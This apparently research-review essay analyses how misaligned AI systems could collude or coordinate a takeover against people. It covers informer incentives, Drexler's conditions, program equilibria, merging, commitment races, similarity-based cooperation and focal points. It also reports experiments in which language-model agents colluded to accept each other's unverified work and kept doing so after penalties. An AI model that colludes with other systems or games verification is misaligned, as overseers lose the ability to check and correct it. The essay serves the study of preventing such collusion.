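Being first is important because it makes each conspirator worry about the others. Suppose silence is worth 2 to each of two conspirators, allowing for the risk that someone finds them out anyway. The first to confess gets 0, and a conspirator whom another has exposed loses 10. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. With p as the probability that the other will confess, the two choices are worth

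staying silent: 2 − 12p

confessing: −5p.

Confessing is better once p is above 2/7, or about 29 percent. Without leniency, a conspirator would never confess, because confessing would only bring punishment on itself. With leniency, two conspirators who trust each other still stay silent, but the leniency programme becomes more effective as the cartel grows. In a group of eight, a member who thinks each of the others is 95 percent likely to stay silent still faces a 30 percent chance that at least one of the seven will talk. This is a stag hunt like the earlier one between two informers, and a reward of more than 2 for the first confession would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma.

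Idowu and colleagues propose similar programmes for AI agents. They describe Banerjee's scheme for software that sets prices, which guarantees the revenue of the first seller to abandon a collusive price if the others try to punish it. In theory, the guarantee makes every seller want to cut its price first, so the collusion ends without anyone having to pay.

A company that confesses can carry on selling trucks, but an AI that confesses has shown that it is misaligned, which gives its developers a good reason to retrain or replace it. Immunity is worth nothing to the AI unless it also rules out retraining and replacement, or comes with a payment like the one Redwood Research proposes for early schemers. Legal rights for AI systems could make either promise more credible.

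Idowu and colleagues discuss other difficulties:

- An agent might make false reports to get rid of a competitor.
- A report from an AI may be harder to verify than the emails and documents a human informer can supply.
- Developers can copy, modify or reset an agent so cheaply that it may escape any punishment.
- Other agents might learn to punish informers, which matters most when they will deal with each other for a long time.
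- Agents might take turns colluding and informing in order to collect the rewards.
- Agents that have drifted into collusion through training may have nothing inside them that represents it as collusion, and so nothing to confess.

The last difficulty matters less for a takeover than for setting prices. Systems that agree to divide a prize must somehow keep track of the agreement.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026), a proposal for groups of robots, uses deposits to discourage false reports. Each robot pays a deposit when it joins and loses it if another robot proves that it colluded. An informer pays a second deposit when it files a report. If the report is valid, the informer gets this deposit back with a reward; otherwise it loses the deposit. With a reward of 3 and a deposit of 1, a false report is profitable on average if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. A deposit of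 9 raises that threshold to 75 percent, but then honest informers also need to be at least 75 percent sure that people will believe them. Deposits help only if whoever checks the reports can tell true ones from false ones fairly well. Like Salib and Goldstein's penalties, they also work only on an AI that owns something.

It is also unclear how much incentives affect current AI agents. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, simple learning programs that set prices almost stopped colluding when the penalty for high prices was large enough. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found something quite different with language models. Pairs of agents checked each other's coding work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the full record of it, but the record was too long to send through the channel between them. Accepting usually earned more points,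 so the agents learned to accept work without seeing the full record. Cahyono saved 45 such pairs from three models once they were colluding, and then changed the conditions.

Even after being told that rewards had stopped, pairs of agents accepted each other's unverified work in 56, 100 and 97 percent of episodes across three models. An unexplained penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance had no significant effect. When a message naming the violation accompanied the penalty, the collusion rate fell to 19 percent in one model but only to 82 and 86 percent in the others.

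The penalties lasted only four episodes, and Cahyono tested no reward for informing, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about leniency. The agents were also breaking a rule that they had no way to follow honestly. When Cahyono told them that complete records would now fit through the channel, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Still, a leniency programme works by changing what conspirators stand to gain, and these agents often carried on after their gains had changed. Such agents may also not be inclined to inform, since none informed on the others in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The coalition models describe more capable systems that plan around their own goals, and those systems might respond to a good offer much more readily.

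### Drexler's conditions

If offers are unreliable, people could try to arrange matters so that AI systems have trouble colluding in the first place. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that this is possible even with superintelligent systems, as long as there are many of them and they differ enough. He repeated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with these conditions:

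| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| it needs only a few systems | it needs many |
| it can succeed without some of them | one defector is enough to ruin it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| any two can communicate freely | information passes only through a few limited channels |
| they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decides once and sees little |
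| they all know that these things are true | they lack shared knowledge of their situation |

In Drexler's main example, several different AI systems propose answers to a question, others look for mistakes, and people choose among the answers. He thinks developers would want most of the conditions on the right anyway, because varied proposals and independent critics produce better answers.

The first two conditions interact. Suppose each system has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal to a conspiracy, independently of the others. If all must stay loyal, the conspiracy has an 86 percent chance of holding among three systems, 36 percent among 20 and 8 percent among 50. But if any 15 of the 20 are enough, the conspiracy almost always holds. Adding systems then helps the conspirators by giving them more potential partners.

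Whether the systems choose independently matters just as much. Twenty copies of one model in the same situation may all make the same choice, in which case the conspiracy holds with probability 0.95, as if there were only one system. In the exchange about *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies might not produce very different systems if they all used similar training methods and data.

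Using different models may help prevent collusion, but Cahyono's results suggest that it isn't enough while agents are still rewarded for accepting unverified work. With that reward in place, Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a new agent from a different model. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The remaining colluder made a difference, since collusion was less common between two new agents from the same two models. Without the reward, the new agents never joined in, at least when they came from the same model as the old ones.

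The evidence for limiting memory is better. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memory after the reward had stopped, collusion ended in every case. Deleting part of the memory ended it in only one of nine combinations of model and deleted part. This supports Drexler's condition that each system should decide once, without a history. A reader who replied to Ruthenis had made a similar suggestion, pointing out that much software handles a request and then forgets it. An AI used this way would have no information about who had sent the request or what it had done a moment earlier, and would have little opportunity to negotiate.

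Drexler's conditions can also conflict. Giving systems different roles makes them less alike, but it may also make their abilities complementary, and complementary abilities held the first coalition of three together. That coalition could agree on a stable division but suffered badly if any member left. Specialised systems might therefore agree on terms more easily, but a single informer could do their coalition more damage. Drexler would also add critics whose task is to find fault with the other systems. To recruit a critic, a coalition would have to offer it more than it gains by doing its job. This assumes that the critic wants what its developers rewarded it for, which is uncertain if it is misaligned.

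Drexler shows that people could build systems in which collusion would be difficult, but they may not do so. An agent that manages a long project needs at least some memory and free communication, which a system that answers one question at a time can do without, and companies have strong commercial reasons to provide both. One honest critic may be enough to expose a false answer, but a coalition trying to seize control can succeed despite honest systems outside it if they don't learn of the plan in time or can't stop it.

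## Binding agreements between systems that can inspect each other

The coalition models above assume that members can bind themselves to a division of the gains. Companies rely on courts for this, but AI systems that plan to take power from people cannot, and a takeover may leave no later rounds in which to punish cheating. A promise between them may still be credible if the system receiving it can first check it by reading the code that determines what the other will do.

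### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made this idea precise in 2004. As Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma once, but each submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then either cooperates or defects. The two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a kind of Nash equilibrium, if neither Alice nor Bob could do better by submitting a different one.

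The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of the original dilemma, Alice and Bob get 3 each if both submit it. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Unlike in the ordinary game, Alice can't switch to defecting without changing Bob's move, because any switch changes the text his program reads. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even though they play only once.

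Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since if both programs always defect, neither player gains by changing theirs. Inspection can also make many unequal deals as secure as a fair one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a general result that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the game allows, provided each player gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to, which is 1 here. For example, Alice's program might defect half the time while Bob's always cooperates, as long as each program's text exactly matches what the other checks for. Alice then averages 4 and Bob 1.5, and either would get 1 or less by changing programs.

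Cooperating only with programs that have identical source code is fragile, because one extra space breaks the match. AI systems from rival developers would almost never match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to incompatible cliques in an all-out war. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out the list in advance.

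### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it, however the partner's code is written, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the length of the proofs the program may search for and call the result DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If DUPOC's rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no partner can exploit it, because it cooperates only with partners that cooperate with it.

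Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, provided that the limit on proof length is high enough. This result is harder to predict, because each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, which is a search for a proof about the first one's search, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search would reach the limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

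The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can prove statements about its own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway.

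Now let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if P has a short enough proof, each program will find a proof that its partner cooperates. Both will then cooperate, which makes P true.
2. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
4. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

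Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S, this proves that both programs cooperate, so by step 1 they do. We have now shown that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is S itself. The system can reproduce this argument, so S does have a proof. A proof of cooperation follows, and neither program has to trace the other's reasoning about its own.

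Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can use different programming languages and even different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. Critch and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require certainty. It cooperates with probability q once it has proved that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 80 percent when q is 0.9.

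The same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two CUPOD programs ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. Critch and colleagues compare CUPODs to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well, and warn that greater openness could end the cooperation. AI systems that trust each other by default might likewise stop once they can inspect each other.

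Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself but defects against a partner that always cooperates, earning 5 points instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Members of a coalition built this way could be completely reliable with each other and still cheat anyone who never retaliates.

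These proofs may take a lot of computation to find. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that cooperation survives a limit on proof length, but *Math for AI safety* (2026), by the mathematician Levine, lists how high the limit must be as an open problem. If a program tries every possible text in order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that two programs could try a known proof of cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second, although the details would depend on how each program works.

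Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that needs no proofs. With a probability of 1 percent it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it runs its partner's program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately, after about 100 steps on average, and every program in the chain then copies that move. A program that always defects would average 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.04 against it, far less than the 3 each player gets when both cooperate. With three players, however, each program has two others to simulate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that the simulations then multiply, with each starting 1.98 new ones on average. A method that works for a pair of AI systems may therefore fail for a larger coalition.

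### What partial transparency changes

Real systems usually know much less about each other. One AI may only be able to ask another questions, or may know only which company built it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by replacing the partner's source code with a belief, which is a list of the programs the partner might be and a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines what belief each program produces in its partner. If every program produces the same belief, inspection reveals nothing and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the belief always identifies the program exactly, the game is the one Tennenholtz studied.

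Information about a partner helps only if it limits what the partner can do. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are then those of the ordinary game, so both players defect. For example, a system that can tell a test from a real interaction can pass every test and still defect in a real one. AI systems would face this problem when evaluating each other, as people do when evaluating AI systems.

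Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. One theorem establishes what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a partner that defects, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

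Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the earlier paper by Critch and colleagues, which stated that a program that defects if it can prove "my cooperation implies your defection" would cooperate with a partner that always cooperates. The program actually defects against everyone once its proof limit is high enough. Even specialists can therefore be wrong about how two programs of a few lines each will interact. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search for a proof will fail.

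The experiments used eight programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, four that simulate how the partner treats other programs, and DUPOC and CUPOD. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. As populations of these programs evolved, those that scored above average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every population.

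Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the minimum probability a program must assign to its partner being one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. One kind of signal made programs with similar behaviour hard to tell apart, and the other did the same for programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

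| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

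The exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern because they depend on an assumed answer to the unsolved problem about proof length. Under the opposite answer, about 96 percent of populations still reached full cooperation when transparency was complete, but there was no longer a single threshold at each level of caution. The choice of programs also affects the results. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which defects only against DUPOC, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent. None of the original eight programs was built to look like a cooperator and then defect, although their theorem suggests that this kind would do the most damage.

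### From small programs to trained networks

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from a line of code that determines when it cooperates. Levine notes that even the engineers who design such a system often can't follow its thinking except by reading the text it produces while it reasons. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AI systems reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their programs and large neural networks, but they expect interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a network, to narrow it.

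Better tools for reading networks would solve only part of the problem, because what a system does also depends on its instructions, its memory and the software around it. A partner would need to know that the network it inspected is the one that will act, and that nobody will retrain that network before it keeps its promise. An AI system without autonomy is therefore in a poor position to bind itself, since its developers can change what it will do.

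However, AI systems may not need a proof. Suppose Bob's system judges correctly with probability r whether Alice's system will cooperate, and cooperates only if it expects her system to. In the original dilemma, Alice's system then earns 3r on average by cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r by defecting, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. AI systems might judge each other that accurately long before anyone can prove a theorem about a neural network. Levine warns that AI systems transparent to one another could collude in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

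The tools that would help AI systems check each other would also help people check them. An AI that could show people it meant to keep a bargain would partly solve the commitment problem that makes war between AIs and people more likely. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control what AI agents can learn about each other. If people can inspect two systems that can't inspect each other, people may get most of the benefit without making collusion easier.

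### Merging into one successor

Two AI systems could also avoid having to trust each other for long by merging into one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies choosing whether to trade or merge. If they trade, they have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each side has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to make sure its managers and employees serve it rather than themselves. AI systems could instead build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own goals, and hand over everything they have to it. Since the new AI would have the goals they had agreed on, nobody would have to keep monitoring it. Dai thinks a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily in this way. If so, a multipolar takeoff could become unipolar without a war.

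The merging systems would need to verify that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal only while they are building it. Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That may be true of software that engineers write line by line, but it isn't true of networks that get their goals from training, because the merging systems would have to train a chosen goal into the new AI, which their own developers failed to do with them.

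The two systems would also have to check that neither held back resources or kept a copy of itself, and the one that handed over its resources first would take a risk. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe research on disarmament, a similar problem in which players take turns giving up options and check each step before taking the next. Sometimes no schedule of steps works, because at some point one side would do better to stop.

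A merged AI that maximizes a weighted average of two goals may spend all its resources on one of them. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and gives both goals equal weight. Each unit produces 1.1 points for the first system's goal or 1 point for the second's. The merged AI gets the highest total by spending all 100 units on the first goal, so the second system gets nothing despite the equal weights. If each goal had diminishing returns, the merged AI would divide the resources, though perhaps not equally. The systems could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing on shares of the resources instead of weights.

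Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai noticed that two AI systems that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a rational AI, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. For example, if both want a prize that they can't divide, they might accept an AI that tosses a coin for it, but neither would accept one that was sure to give it to the other. The merged AI would have to prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results, which no rational agent does in standard decision theory.

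Dai also considers systems that change their own goals to a common one instead of building a successor. A trusted third party could check that each has done so. This process might stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* raises a more basic objection to both proposals, which is that AI systems may have no explicit goals to combine. Merging would then be about as hard for them as it is for people.

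### When commitment leads to conflict

A system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat. This worried Jesse Clifton, who wrote a 2019 research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving AI. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk that starts from his agenda, argues that AI systems could fail to reach a bargain even if they were extremely intelligent and each was aligned with its own developer. Suppose one system proposes a way to divide some territory, and the other has committed itself to reject any unfair offer so that nobody can exploit it. If they disagree about what is fair, they end up in a war that both wanted to avoid.

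Such disagreements can arise even when both sides are reasonable. Suppose two systems are dividing a prize of 100 and will get nothing if they fight. System A has no use for more than 50, while system B can use all of it. One well-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division with the highest product of the two gains, which gives 50 to each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets 33 and B gets 67, two-thirds of what each could use. If A has bound itself to insist on the first rule and B on the second, their demands add up to 117 and they fight.

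If the systems negotiated about which rule to use, they would face the original problem again, because each rule favours one of them. The Center sees no guarantee that greater intelligence would end this regress. The systems might also disagree about facts, for example if one makes a real threat and the other takes it for a bluff. Inspection could settle that kind of dispute by showing whether the commitment exists, but it couldn't settle which division is fair.

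The Center expects these clashes to be more likely between systems that different developers train separately, since a system learns to bargain with partners like those it met in training. It cites evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to share some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers were usually between 42 and 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. The comparison suggests that upbringing shapes what people consider acceptable, though upbringing is only loosely similar to AI training.

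The possibility of binding oneself also creates a reason to do it first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a firm demand whenever fighting would cost it more, no matter how outrageous the demand is. Suppose two of them are dividing 10 units and will share equally if neither makes a commitment. If only one commits itself to taking 8, the other accepts 2 rather than fight and get nothing. If both commit to taking 8, they fight and both get nothing. With p as the probability that the other side commits, the two choices are worth

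committing: 8(1 − p)

waiting: 2p + 5(1 − p).

Committing is better whenever p, the probability that the other system commits, is below 60 percent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 60 percent of the time, they fight 36 percent of the time, and each averages 3.2 instead of the 5 it could have had.

Being first in this race depends on what each side knows as well as on timing, because a commitment works if the other side learns of it before making its own. An agent that inspects its partner before deciding may therefore find a demand it would rather accept than fight, while an agent that commits without looking can't be influenced this way. The ability to read each other's code makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it gives agents a reason to bind themselves before they have read or thought very much.

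A system can make greedy demands unprofitable without always fighting over them. If it considers 5 a fair share for the other side, it can accept a demand for 8 with a probability slightly below 5/8. The other side then gets less than 5 on average, so it would do better to ask for 5. This works well when the disagreement is small, since a demand for 5.5 would still succeed about 91 percent of the time. In the dispute over the prize of 100, B would accept A's demand for 50 only about two times in three, so a serious risk of war would remain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally offered a more complete solution. After its author found a potentially fatal flaw, an April 2025 update reduced the claim to preventing disaster when the two sides' demands overlap slightly.

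Developers may be able to deal with the problem more easily than the systems they build. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that developers don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour their own system, so they have less to argue about. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together. Levine describes another approach, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. The people who deploy the agents change the agents' options and incentives so that none of those people are worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play. These measures could prevent a destructive war between AI systems. But if some of the systems are misaligned, the measures could also make it easier to form a coalition against people, because systems that agree on what is fair have less to settle before acting together.

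## Coordination without any agreement

To make a binding agreement, AI systems have to exchange terms and check that the others will keep them, and people may be able to prevent both. The systems could still act together without one. Systems that reason alike can each treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will do. Systems that learned from the same data may find the same option obvious. Systems that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate afterwards.

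### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Suppose two exact copies of an AI system play the original prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. The copies have the same instructions and information, so they will make the same choice. Either both will get 3 or both will get 1, which seems a good reason to cooperate. But neither copy can affect the other's choice, and each gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so there also seems to be a good reason to defect.

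An agent that follows evidential decision theory has reason to cooperate, because it weighs everything its act is evidence for, including things the act doesn't cause. An agent that follows causal decision theory weighs only the act's effects, so it has reason to defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the evidential calculation in general form. Suppose the other system makes the same choice as this one with probability p, whichever choice that is. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5(1 − p) + p, so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. The values and threshold are the same for a system whose partner reads it correctly with probability p, but that partner responds to what it reads, whereas here no information passes between the two systems. A causal reasoner therefore treats the chance that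 its partner cooperates as a fixed number c. It expects 3c from cooperating and 1 + 4c from defecting, so it defects even against an exact copy.

David Lewis (1979) showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a visible thousand dollars behind. In Lewis's dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction, and it need not predict yours very accurately. With these sums, an evidential reasoner declines the thousand if it thinks its partner is more than 50.05 percent likely to choose as it does.

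Lewis himself would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. The philosopher Leslie (1991) disagreed. He imagined a double in the other half of a universe who was sure to throw a stone if he threw one. Leslie called throwing his own stone "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and he thought quasi-causing was just as good as real causation for getting things done.

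The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a version of the argument that doesn't need copies. A superrational player assumes that all superrational players will reach the same answer to the same problem, so it picks the strategy that works best if they all use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy is to cooperate.

Players who share a strategy may still need to act differently. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people each decide whether to send a telegram, and anyone who sends one wins a billion dollars if nobody else does. If they all reason their way to the same definite answer, either everyone sends a telegram or nobody does. The superrational strategy is for each to send one with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one telegram only about 38 percent of the time. Identical AI systems would have the same problem if a plan needed exactly one of them to take a risk.

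### Partners that are only similar

The 5/7 threshold assumes that a partner who doesn't choose alike does the opposite. Other assumptions give different thresholds:

| If the partner doesn't choose alike, it will | Cooperate if the chance of choosing alike is above |
|---|---|
| do the opposite | 71 percent |
| cooperate anyway | 50 percent |
| defect anyway | 33 percent |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examined how nine language models reason about this by telling them how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Models that calculated an expected value usually assumed that a partner that didn't match them would defect. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat its partner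 as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory recommends. Current models therefore don't share one decision theory.

They also don't examine the evidence for similarity very closely. Some cooperated even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses, which don't predict how a partner will behave. A partner can easily exploit a system that trusts such a score.

Causal reasoners can also cooperate on the basis of similarity if each side's policy responds to a measurement of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies a game in which two players each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest example, cooperating gives the partner a payoff of 3, and defecting gives oneself a payoff of 1. Each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number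 it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

If both players set a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its own policy defects 20 percent of the time, which raises its payoff by 0.2. Its partner's policy also responds to the gap by defecting 10 percent of the time, which lowers the first player's payoff by 0.3. Neither player can gain by changing its threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Each player's choice of policy causally affects what the other policy does, so the argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory.

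Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number describing how different two players are can, with a suitable measure of difference, support all the cooperative outcomes that are possible when programs read each other's code. Under some further conditions, the best equilibrium also gives both players the same payoff, which leaves them less to bargain over. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and two neural networks that took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up there. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies and to defect against random policies, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. Averaged over all 28 pairs, the networks gained a little over half of what full cooperation would have given them beyond the payoff from mutual defection. To cooperate this way, AI systems might therefore need training that steers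 them towards it, as well as a measure of similarity that both sides trust.

### Whether all superintelligences would reason alike

Thane Ruthenis describes a much stronger claim in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. Choosing well means predicting which action will best serve one's goals. There is only one reality to predict, so AI systems will reason more and more alike as they become better reasoners. Each superintelligence could then learn what the others will do by examining its own reasoning. If it decides to conspire against people and share the gains honestly, it can infer that the others have decided the same. People can't take part because they can't reproduce this reasoning, and the AI systems can't predict people as well as they can predict each other.

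But systems that agree about the facts can disagree about what to do. In the copy case, Lewis and an evidential reasoner could agree on every probability and still choose differently. And if all superintelligences settled on causal decision theory, they would reason exactly alike and all defect. Ruthenis answers that a way of reasoning that leads to mutual betrayal is bad, so each system would replace it, knowing that the others would do the same. But a causal reasoner would reply that replacing its own reasoning doesn't make the others replace theirs. It would have a reason to change only if the others could detect the change, as they can in the game with thresholds.

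Small differences between systems can also break the link between their choices. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Even two systems that agree on 95 percent of questions may disagree on the one that matters. Suppose one system notices a chance to cheat that depends on something only it knows. Its cheating would be poor evidence that its partner will cheat too, because the partner doesn't have the same reason. The similarity argument then gives the first system little reason to hold back.

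Larger groups make the problem worse. In Kundu and colleagues' theory, each player assumes that every other player will copy a change of strategy with probability b. When b is 0.9, an equilibrium between two players falls short of the best outcome they could share by at most 10 percent of the range of possible payoffs. With ten players, the shortfall can reach 61 percent.

The evidence on whether models are converging is mixed. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven providers. The models scored much the same on coordination games, but in the prisoner's dilemma Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 percent.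 The argument requires models to make similar choices about cooperation, and greater skill has not yet produced that similarity. The argument is therefore much stronger for copies of one system than for rivals from different developers.

### Focal points

Systems with no temptation to cheat can still fail to coordinate if several options would serve them equally well. Schelling argued in 1960 that focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone involved, can solve this problem. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. They match 1 percent of the time if they choose at random from all 100 numbers, but a third of the time if they choose at random from just 1, 50 and 100, which people often find salient.

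Payoffs can't tell the players which number to choose, because all the matching pairs pay the same. A player has to know how the numbers look to its partner. AI systems have an advantage here, since developers train them on much of the same text and many agents run on the same model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this with 16 language models and 301 people, using questions such as "name a city" or "name a colour". The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

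| | Any answer will do | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the agreement comes from habit, since copies often match without trying. But the models also adjusted their answers to the task. They chose 1 78.8 percent of the time when they were trying to match, but only 5.8 percent of the time when any positive number would do. The last column shows that being alike makes it hard for copies to choose different things, even when they have good reason to. Hofstadter's telegram puzzle illustrates the same problem.

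Aharon and colleagues found clear limits to this ability. The models they tested often matched or beat people, but did worse when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote long justifications and then picked the first item on a randomly ordered list, which works only if the partner sees the list in the same order. Coordination can also be harder between different models. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of one model would choose the same title for a wiki page 30 percent of the time, and two copies of another would do so 64 percent of the time, but one copy of each would agree only about 5 percent of the time.

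### Knowing when to move

For a joint move against people, the systems need a common idea of both what to do and when to do it, and many moments may look equally good. They would need a signal that all of them can observe, such as a widely reported event, and each would have to expect the others to see it and read it the same way. Training data might make some kinds of event stand out, but a system can't learn from it whether its partners have noticed a particular one. Systems that run at different times or receive different information may have no common signal at all.

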